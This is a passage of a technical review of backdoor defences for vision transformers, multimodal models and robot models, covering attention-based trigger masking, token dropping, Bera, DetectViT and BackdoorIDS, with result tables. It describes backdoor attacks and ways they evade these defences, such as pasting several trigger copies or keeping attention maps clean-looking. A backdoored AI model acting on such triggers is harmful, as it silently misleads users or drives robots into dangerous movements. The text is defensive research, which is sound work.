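The procedure doesn't need the trigger's pattern or position, but the user has to choose $b$. Subramanya and colleagues base their choice on the fact that triggers usually take up about 2 to 5% of an image. They also tried squares from 10 to 70 pixels wide on images with the 30-pixel trigger. The attack succeeded least often when the square matched the trigger's width, but every size reduced the success rate compared with no defence, and accuracy on clean source images varied little.

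Larger squares did worse than the matching one, which is surprising because a larger square can hide the whole trigger even when it is slightly off-centre. This may be because a larger square also hides more of the object. It may also be because a larger window includes more of the surroundings in its total, which can move the highest total away from a small, sharp peak.

Subramanya and colleagues say that covering the highlighted region doubles the computation, because the model classifies every image twice. Gradient-weighted rollout also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients, so the total is more than double.

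### Locating a trigger and disabling it

Attack success after covering measures localization only indirectly, because a square can disable a trigger without hiding all of it. In the size experiment, the 10-pixel square covered at most a ninth of the trigger but still lowered the attack success rate.

The IoU scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the trigger the 30-pixel square hid. When two squares of equal size have an IoU of $J$, the fraction of each that lies inside the other is

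$$f = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

The average scores of the three models with attention then give the following upper limits on the average fraction hidden:

| Model | Average IoU | Fraction of trigger hidden, at most | Relative fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 64% | 73% |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 80% | 62% |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 43% | 63% |

CaiT's maps overlap the trigger far more than PatchConv's, but covering the highlighted region reduced attack success by about the same proportion in both. Covering part of the trigger may have been enough to stop the attack in many PatchConv images. Failed attacks, which are most common on PatchConv, may also lower its average IoU, and this could explain the mismatch too. Recording how much of the trigger was covered in each image, and the model's new prediction, would show whether either explanation is correct.

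Covering only part of a trigger can stop the attack because the backdoor may depend on the trigger's details. *BadNets*-style training teaches a model one pattern, and *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that attack success was sensitive to changes in the trigger's appearance or location at test time. In a ViT, painting part of a patch black changes its whole token, including the key that attracts attention and the value that the head passes on.

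A changed prediction doesn't prove that the covered square contained a trigger, because hiding part of the object can also change the prediction (*Beyond Small Patches*, 2026). The method in that study therefore checks each candidate region before removing anything, and compares it with stored examples of harmless and trigger-related regions. It then cleans all the flagged regions in one step. It can still miss a weak trigger when a stronger one in the same image dominates the prediction, because hiding only the weak one doesn't change the prediction.

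### Triggers without a location

Against a whole-image trigger, a square can hide only a small part of the pattern. For WaNet's warp on ViT-Base, Subramanya and colleagues did include a random square as a control:

| Treatment of the warped images | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 41.8% |
| Random square | 39.6% |
| Square chosen by the map | 36.0% |

The map's advantage over a random position is 3.6 percentage points, or 18 images if the test used 50 images from each of the ten pairs. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that the map highlights the area that pushes the image most strongly towards the attacker's class, even though the warp covers the whole image. The result is consistent with this, but the effect is small.

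Covering the highlighted region lowered the success rate of the blended Hello Kitty trigger more, from 86% to 65.2%, averaged over five pairs. The drop is nearly a quarter of the original success rate, although more than 98% of the blended picture remained uncovered. Some parts of the picture may matter much more than others, or the black square may disturb the model wherever it is placed. The test did not include a randomly placed square for comparison, so it can't show how much the map contributed.

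### Tests by other groups

Two other groups tried the defence on models whose backbones they had fine-tuned on poisoned data, so the attention layers could adapt to the trigger. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) tested a 30-pixel covering square with a ViT-Small trained on CIFAR-10. Covering reduced the attack success rate from 97.5% to 34.7% when the trigger was a white square in the corner, and from 100% to 12.6% when it was a grid pattern. It generally failed against non-patch triggers.

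Liu and colleagues tested more attacks on ViT-Base. Two of them need a brief introduction. DBIA plants a backdoor without access to the original training data, using a 48-pixel trigger tuned to attract attention. TrojViT combines a patch trigger with changes to a few vulnerable bits of the model's parameters in memory. The table gives attack success before and after covering:

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
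|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% → 3.0% | 99.7% → 33.6% | 97.8% → 1.6% |
| Attack from Subramanya and colleagues | 81.3% → 72.2% | 69.6% → 56.0% | 83.2% → 81.6% |
| BadViT | 99.9% → 98.4% | 100% → 99.3% | 99.9% → 99.1% |
| DBIA | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| TrojViT | 99.7% → 99.4% | 100% → 99.6% | 100% → 98.2% |
| WaNet | 96.7% → 88.8% | 99.8% → 14.5% | 99.3% → 1.6% |

The BadNets results extend the original finding to a visible trigger and a fine-tuned backbone. However, the attack taken from Subramanya and colleagues, apparently the hidden trigger, lost only 9 points on ImageNet, compared with 45 in their own experiment. The choice of map may partly explain the difference. Liu and colleagues describe the defence as covering the place with the most attention, and their example maps use plain rollout, which doesn't depend on the class. If they also used plain rollout for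 the defence, they tested a weaker version of the defence.

BadViT's result fits worst with the idea that attention makes a trigger easy to remove. Yuan and colleagues tuned its trigger to attract attention, so the square should land on it more often than on most other triggers. Either the map peaked elsewhere, or the part of the trigger left visible was enough to activate the backdoor. DBIA's result may have a simpler explanation, since a 30-pixel square would leave at least 61% of a 48-pixel trigger visible.

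By contrast, covering a single square nearly stopped WaNet on the two CIFAR datasets, even though its trigger has no particular location. On CIFAR-100, this also reduced the WaNet model's clean accuracy from 90.3% to 73.2%. WaNet trains the model to respond only to the exact warp, so a black square may change the image enough that the model no longer responds.

An attacker can also paste several copies of the trigger, and covering one region can't stop such an attack even if the map highlights a trigger every time. Liu and colleagues designed an attack to keep the attention map close to that of a clean image and to work from any patch. With one trigger, covering the highlighted region left the attack's success rate between 40 and 97%, depending on the image set and how they chose the position. With ten triggers, the rate was practically 100% on every set.

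### Dropping the highlighted tokens during training

Covering the region that the map highlights lowers accuracy on clean images, partly because the model never learned to classify images without that region. Subramanya and colleagues therefore covered it during training as well. For each training image, they computed the map for the labelled class and blacked out the 30-pixel square where the map was strongest. In a second version, they removed the corresponding patch tokens from the input. A transformer can process a shorter list of tokens, so this version saves computation and avoids showing the model artificial black squares.

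| Training of ViT-Base | Source accuracy, before → after covering | Attack success, before → after covering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% → 73.2% | 61.4% → 16.4% |
| Black squares | 79.8% → 76.4% | 59.0% → 12.6% |
| Dropped tokens | 88.3% → 82.7% | 42.0% → 8.0% |

Dropping tokens during training gave the best results on both measures, and much of the benefit appeared before anything was covered at test time. In the hidden-trigger attack, the training images contain no visible trigger, so the dropped tokens mostly come from ordinary objects. Subramanya and colleagues think this makes the model rely more on large areas of the image and less on any small region, such as a trigger.

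The size of the gain is uncertain. An average over ten pairs with 50 images each must be a multiple of 0.2 points, but the exact source accuracy with dropped tokens is 88.33%, so that row probably comes from a different set of pairs or images. Some source classes are much easier than others.

The method might work differently with visible BadNets triggers. If the map highlighted the trigger in poisoned training images, dropping those tokens would remove the pattern the model was supposed to learn. Subramanya and colleagues don't report testing this.

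### Removing tokens inside the model

Defences for larger models often act on image tokens instead of pixels. Zhang and colleagues suppressed the most attended image tokens in LLaVA from its middle layers onward, which reduced the success rate of six attacks on questions about images from about 99% or more to less than 5%. They also tried removing 90% of the image tokens at random, a control missing from the ViT experiments on patch triggers, and the attacks succeeded about as often as before.

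The choice of tokens therefore matters, but Zhang and colleagues' method may remove much more than the trigger. If all attention were split evenly among LLaVA's 576 image tokens, each would receive about 0.0017. By default, the method removed a token if its attention exceeded 0.0001 in any head. Zhang and colleagues suggest that answers remain accurate because earlier layers have already incorporated the harmless content.

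They remove tokens only from images that a separate test has flagged. Without this test, the BadNets model's score on clean questions fell from 62.6 to 52.5. A ViT user could likewise preserve clean accuracy by covering only suspicious images. Huang and colleagues' *DetectViT*, for example, could flag these images, because it detects triggers from attention statistics, though it doesn't locate them.

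### Rebuilding the image for a robot

In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) developed Bera, a defence for robot models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. A backdoor can make such a robot hit a table when a certain object, the trigger, is in view. In their example heatmaps, attention was similar for clean and triggered images in the early layers and moved to the trigger only in the deeper layers.

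Bera combines two tests to find the trigger. The first compares each final image token $b_j$ with tokens from clean, successful runs, using their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$s_j = (b_j - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b_j - \mu)$$

A high $s_j$ marks a token that is unusual given how much each feature normally varies. The second test averages the attention that each image token receives in the middle and late layers. It sorts the tokens of each layer into six groups by attention and selects the group with the highest average. Some group always has the highest average, even in a clean image, so Bera removes only tokens that fail both tests. Li and colleagues chose six groups to match the robot arm's six joints, although it isn't clear why the number of joints should affect how attention is distributed.

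A decoder then fills in the patches of the suspicious tokens from the rest of the image, and the robot acts on the rebuilt picture. Unlike a black square, a plausible background doesn't add an obvious new object to the scene. *Februus* did something similar for CNNs, using Grad-CAM.

Li and colleagues tested two models on four tasks: grasping a can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. They poisoned 30% of the training data, and the trigger was a checkerboard that filled 10% of the view. The averages over the four tasks, with 30 trials each, were:

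| Model | Attack success, before → after | Success on clean trials, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.3% → 5.0% | 82.5% → 80.0% |
| DexGraspVLA | 93.3% → 8.3% | 87.5% → 85.8% |

In clean trials, no task lost more than one success in 30. With the trigger in view, DexGraspVLA performed the correct action in 74.2% of trials after the image was rebuilt, compared with 34.2% for the best competing method. In roughly one trial in six, the robot avoided the dangerous movement but still failed at its task.

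To see which parts of Bera matter, Li and colleagues replaced them one at a time. They scored each version by the average of its clean success rate and the percentage of attacks that failed:

| Version of Bera on DexGraspVLA | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.5 |
| Without the attention test | 78.8 |
| Blanking the tokens instead of rebuilding the image | 68.3 |
| Without the test for unusual tokens | 57.5 |

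The attention test contributed the least of the three parts. With only the attention test and the decoder, and no test for unusual tokens, the score was only about 10 points above that of the undefended model (47.1). In these robots, attention helped narrow down a list of suspicious tokens but was poor at finding the trigger by itself. Bera also worked less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fits naturally into a scene with drinks and household items.

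## Flagging triggered images from attention statistics

A detector that only flags suspicious images, before any masking, can use any unusual property of the attention weights because it doesn't have to locate the trigger. In *DetectViT*, Huang and colleagues compare the attention heads with one another.

### Agreement and spread between heads

*DetectViT* starts with the class token's attention in each head, rescaled to sum to 1 over the patches. Huang and colleagues argue that on a clean image the heads attend to different places but concentrate their attention to a similar degree. A trigger can disturb this pattern through complete or partial hijacking. In complete hijacking, a conspicuous patch draws the attention of nearly all the heads in a layer. In partial hijacking, a faint blended pattern affects the heads unevenly, so that some attend to almost every patch and others to only a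 few. Both terms concern the class token's attention, unlike the hijacking heads that Lyu and colleagues counted.

To detect complete hijacking, Huang and colleagues measure how far the heads agree. They average the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $H$ heads in a layer and keep the value of the highest layer:

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_{\ell}\ \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}}\sum_{h<h'} \frac{\tilde a^{(\ell,h)}\cdot \tilde a^{(\ell,h')}}{\lVert \tilde a^{(\ell,h)}\rVert\,\lVert \tilde a^{(\ell,h')}\rVert}$$

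Two heads that attend to entirely different patches have a similarity of 0, and two heads with the same distribution have a similarity of 1. For partial hijacking, they compute the entropy of each head's distribution, which is low when a few patches receive most of the attention. They then take the variance of the entropy between heads, again in the layer where it is highest:

$$e^{(\ell,h)} = -\sum_{j} \tilde a^{(\ell,h)}_j \ln \tilde a^{(\ell,h)}_j, \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_{\ell}\ \mathrm{Var}_h\!\left(e^{(\ell,h)}\right)$$

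Heads can also agree closely without a trigger. Heads that all spread their attention evenly have a similarity of exactly 1, and heads that all attend to the same background sink have a similarity close to 1. In the three models with patch triggers, the average agreement in the highest layer was 0.84 to 0.93 on clean images, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 on triggered ones.

Neither score is sensitive to a single captured head. Suppose a layer has 12 heads and 196 patches, and a captured head gives 70% of its attention to the trigger and spreads the rest evenly over the other patches. If all 12 heads are captured, agreement is 1. If one of them instead attends evenly to all patches, agreement falls to 0.85, which is within the range for clean images. If one head is captured and the other 11 attend evenly, the variance in entropy is 0.73, compared with 2.38 when half the heads are captured. *DetectViT*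 could therefore miss a backdoor that relies on one or two heads.

### Detection rates

The user sets a threshold for each score by running 64 to 128 clean images from any source through the model. The threshold is the mean of their scores plus three standard deviations, $\tau = \mu + 3\sigma$. *DetectViT* flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold.

Huang and colleagues tested four attacks, with a trigger on 5% of the test images. BadViT and TrojViT use tuned patches, as described earlier. BadCLIP plants a tuned patch trigger in CLIP. BadVision blends a tuned pattern into the whole image and poisons the image encoder of LLaVA, which then describes an aeroplane that isn't there. With 128 calibration images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the results were:

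| Attack | Model and test images | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T, Caltech-101 | 100% | 1.58% |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S, Tiny ImageNet | 90.8% | 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 100% | 0.17% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions | 96.0% | 3.00% |

Five other detectors did worse overall. On BadViT, for instance, they flagged 64 to 91% of the triggered images and 10 to 62% of the clean ones.

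Using each score alone shows what it contributes. Each cell gives the share of triggered images flagged, then the share of clean images:

| Attack | Agreement only | Entropy variance only |
|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% / 0.54% | 80.4% / 1.06% |
| TrojViT | 90.4% / 4.22% | 44.2% / 1.76% |
| BadCLIP | 100% / 0.02% | 89.5% / 0.16% |
| BadVision | 0% / 0% | 96.0% / 3.00% |

Entropy variance flags nearly all of the blended triggers, while agreement between heads flags none. Entropy variance also flags most of the BadViT and BadCLIP patches, so an image can show both high agreement and high entropy variance. Heads may converge in one layer and diverge in another. They can also focus on the same patch to different degrees. For example, two heads that give a patch 99% and 60% of their attention have a similarity of 0.999 but entropies of 0.1 and 2.8.

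The shape of the trigger also doesn't determine which score detects it. DRUPE, one of five further attacks in the study, uses a patch trigger but is designed to keep the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones. *DetectViT* caught 95.6% of DRUPE's triggered images, almost all through entropy variance. Across the five attacks, it flagged 93 to 99% of triggered images and 0.6 to 7.1% of clean ones.

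All three patch triggers in the main tests fill whole patches of the model's grid. BadCLIP's trigger is 32 pixels wide and centred in the image, so it coincides with the middle patch of a 7 by 7 grid. When Yuan and colleagues moved a white square off the grid, they no longer saw a shift on the average map. A trigger that straddles patches would therefore be a harder test for the agreement score. Attackers can also weaken such signals on purpose, though this sometimes makes the attack less effective.

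### False alarms and calibration

If the scores of clean images followed a normal distribution, each threshold would flag less than 0.15% of them, so the two together would flag less than 0.3%. Only the BadCLIP result is that low, and it depends on the calibration images. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with six other image collections:

| Attack | Clean images flagged, lowest to highest of seven collections | Median |
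|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 1.58–9.39% | 2.94% |
| TrojViT | 3.66–13.73% | 6.47% |
| BadCLIP | 0.17–8.52% | 6.34% |
| BadVision | 0.16–5.84% | 3.00% |

These figures are for 128 calibration images. With 64, the highest rate was 20.33%, for TrojViT after calibration on food photographs. The share of triggered images that *DetectViT* detected varied much less. With 128 images, it was 89 to 93% for TrojViT, 91 to 97% for BadVision, and 100% for the other two attacks.

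The shape of the distribution explains only a small part of the excess. On TrojViT's clean test images, 99.1% of the agreement scores lay within three standard deviations of their mean. A threshold computed from those test images would have flagged at most 0.9% of them, but the threshold from iNaturalist flagged 4.2%. The rest of the excess must come from differences between the calibration and test images, including chance differences in such a small sample. Users who have trusted images like those the model will process should probably calibrate on them.

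For BadViT and BadCLIP, a better threshold could remove nearly all false alarms, because the scores of clean and triggered images hardly overlap (the area under the ROC curve rounds to 1.00 for both). TrojViT's area is 0.95, so adjusting its threshold to reduce false alarms would also miss more triggered images.

A false positive rate of 1.58% sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on how many images contain a trigger. If $p$ is the share of triggered images, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

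$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

In the BadViT test, *DetectViT* flagged all 458 triggered images and about 137 of the 8,686 clean ones, so 77% of the alarms were correct. An attacker in the real world may use the trigger far less often. If 100 of 100,000 images contained it, the detector would catch all 100 but also flag about 1,580 clean images, and only 6% of its alarms would be correct. With the rates from the main test, the four attacks compare as follows:

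| Attack | Correct alarms if 5% of images are triggered | Correct alarms if 0.1% are triggered |
|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 77% | 6% |
| TrojViT | 45% | 1.5% |
| BadCLIP | 97% | 37% |
| BadVision | 63% | 3% |

At BadCLIP's median false positive rate of 6.34%, the 37% would drop to 1.6%. *DetectViT* is therefore more useful for choosing images for a second check than for rejecting them outright. A false alarm does little harm if the next step is only to cover the brightest region of the map and classify the image again.

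### TrojViT and the unchanged encoder

TrojViT is the most informative of the four attacks because it shows what the detector responds to. In *TrojViT*, Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022) first tuned the trigger on the original model, both to attract attention and to favour the attacker's class. They then changed 213 of the roughly 22 million weights in DeiT-small, all in the last attention layer and the classification layer. Huang and colleagues changed only the classification head, leaving the encoder, which contains all the attention layers, free of the backdoor.

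A model with the same encoder and a clean classification head would produce the same attention weights, as with the frozen backbones of Subramanya and colleagues. *DetectViT* would flag the same 90.8% of triggered images in that model, although it has no backdoor. The detector responds to the pattern in the image, so an alarm is not evidence that anyone poisoned the encoder. For the same reason, the detection rate can't show that poisoning causes attention to concentrate.

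Even without a backdoor, TrojViT's trigger sent 31.2% of ImageNet images to the attacker's class in DeiT-small and 6.7% in ViT-Base. Such a trigger is partly an adversarial patch, like those that Gu, Tresp and Qin tested on clean models. Huang and colleagues point out that *DetectViT* should also flag some adversarial patches. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) gives examples of adversarial patches that draw a large amount of attention in individual heads of an ordinary DeiT. *ViTGuard* (2024) uses attention and the class token to detect adversarial images, with no backdoor involved.

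The same question arises for BadViT, whose trigger Yuan and colleagues also tuned on a clean model. Running the triggered images through clean versions of the poisoned encoders would answer it, but Huang and colleagues do not report this control. Their test of BadEncoder, which poisons the encoder and uses a simple coloured patch, suggests that a trigger can be detected from attention even if it wasn't tuned. *DetectViT* flagged 99.4% of BadEncoder's triggered images and 5.3% of clean ones. A coloured patch may also stand out in a clean encoder's attention, so this test needs the same control.

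Catching adversarial patches as well as triggers may be useful for screening images, but finding out whether a model has a backdoor requires a different test. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that take images as input. It compares a model's attention on clean images with that of the developer's official version, and it doesn't need any triggered images.

Huang and colleagues state that their method, *DetectViT*, also can't detect backdoors that respond to natural features of an unfamiliar kind of image rather than to a pattern the attacker adds.

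### Masking the image step by step

The same team's earlier method, *BackdoorIDS*, looks for a sudden change as parts of the image disappear. It doesn't read attention weights, although Huang and colleagues explain it in terms of attention. Their procedure needs only the encoder and the image:

1. Divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid and mask its 256 squares one after another in random order, stopping when three quarters are gone.
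2. Record the encoder's output vector, or embedding, at each step.
3. Average the cosine distance $d_{ij}$ between the first $k = 5$ embeddings and multiply it by a scaling factor $s$, which is 50 for CLIP and LLaVA:

$$r = \frac{s}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}$$

4. Group all the embeddings with a clustering algorithm that uses $r$ as its radius, and flag the image if they form more than one group.

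While the trigger works, it should determine most of the embedding, so masking harmless squares changes the embedding little and the radius is small. Once masking disables the trigger, the embedding should jump towards the image's ordinary content and start a second group. A clean image's embedding changes more evenly as squares are masked.

In the comparison published with *DetectViT*, *BackdoorIDS* flagged 80.8% of BadViT's triggered images. Some of the misses may be due to the trigger's position, which is mostly within one square. A trigger entirely inside a single square has a one in four chance of never being masked.

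In its own experiments, *BackdoorIDS* flagged 83 to 97% of triggered images across five models, but also 17 to 28% of clean ones. For BadCLIP on a ViT, it flagged 95.8% of triggered images and 25.8% of clean ones. If 5% of images were triggered, only about one alarm in six would be correct. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 squares lowered the rates to 86.4% and 6.7%. The later comparison reports 93.2% and 16.9% for the same attack, both lower than the original 95.8% and 25.8%, as they would be with a larger clustering radius.

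Some of the triggered images that *BackdoorIDS* misses are failed attacks. For DRUPE on a ResNet-34, the trigger produced the attacker's class in 89.5% of the detected images but only 49.0% of the missed ones.

On TrojViT, *BackdoorIDS* flagged 5.0% of triggered images, a lower rate than the 10.8% of clean images it flagged by mistake. The same triggers had made the attention heads agree strongly enough for *DetectViT* to catch nine out of ten. Attention heads can therefore converge on a trigger without the abrupt change in the embedding that *BackdoorIDS* relies on. This change may be missing because TrojViT spreads its trigger over several patches, so random masking removes it piece by piece. It may also be missing because the trigger never dominated the embedding, since the backdoor was in the classification head.

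### Do blended triggers take all the attention?

*BackdoorIDS* is based on the claim that both patch triggers and blended triggers leave almost no attention for the harmless content of an image. Huang and colleagues support this with example maps but don't count how often it happens. Their detection rates can't confirm the claim, since the method also works on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have no attention weights. A jump in the embedding shows that the trigger strongly influenced the output, but not whether it did so through attention.

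By contrast, the average maps of Yuan and colleagues showed no visible shift for the blended Hello Kitty picture. Differences between this attack and BadVision could explain the result. BadVision's attacker tunes the pattern and trains the encoder directly to respond to it, whereas the Hello Kitty picture is arbitrary and the attacker only poisoned the data for one epoch of fine-tuning. Averaging over the heads may also have hidden a response.

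*DetectViT* supports a weaker version of the claim. In the highest layer, the variance in entropy across heads averaged 2.26 on images with BadVision's trigger and 1.04 on clean ones. The exponential of a head's entropy can be read as the number of patches it effectively attends to. By that measure, a typical head differs from the layer's average by a factor of about 4.5 on triggered images and 2.8 on clean ones. Heads clearly differ more in how they divide their attention on triggered images, but this doesn't mean that they ignore the harmless content, which shares every patch with the trigger.

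There is also a theoretical reason to expect blended triggers to look less unusual on a map. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, consider a model that attends only to patches containing the trigger. If $\alpha$ is the total attention on the image and the trigger covers $n$ patches, the entropy can be at most

$$\alpha \ln\frac{n}{\alpha}$$

If a trigger captures all the attention on the image, the attention entropy can be at most 1.4 for a trigger on 4 patches and 6.4 for one on all 576 patches of LLaVA's encoder. The higher limit is the entropy of perfectly even attention. A patch trigger that captures attention must therefore concentrate it, while a blended trigger, which covers the whole image, can work with attention as spread out as on a clean image. This argument assumes an idealized model, but it fits the attention maps of Yuan and colleagues better than the claim in *BackdoorIDS*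 does.

### Models without a class token

*DetectViT* depends on the class token's attention, and Huang and colleagues leave models without a class token, such as Swin, to future work. One could instead measure the attention each patch receives from the others, but Swin's local windows would keep most patches from attending to the trigger even if the heads favoured it. Agreement between heads would have to be measured separately for each window. *BackdoorIDS* avoids the problem because it needs only embeddings.

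In language models that take images, the token about to be generated can stand in for the class token. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) maps the attention from this token to the image, averaged over the heads of each layer. In its examples, attention on poisoned images shifts progressively towards a patch trigger, while attention on clean images stays spread over the relevant content.

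In *TCAP*, Liu and colleagues use the first generated token and add up each head's attention on the system instructions, the image and the user's question, ignoring positions within the image. The measure therefore also applies to blended triggers and to triggers in the text. When the image contained a trigger, a few heads in the deeper layers moved attention from the instructions to the image, and others did the opposite. Averaging over all heads would largely hide these changes, so *TCAP* first selects the heads whose attention to the instructions separates the training examples into distinct groups. This selection requires a set of examples, some of them poisoned, which a user who receives one image at a time doesn't have.
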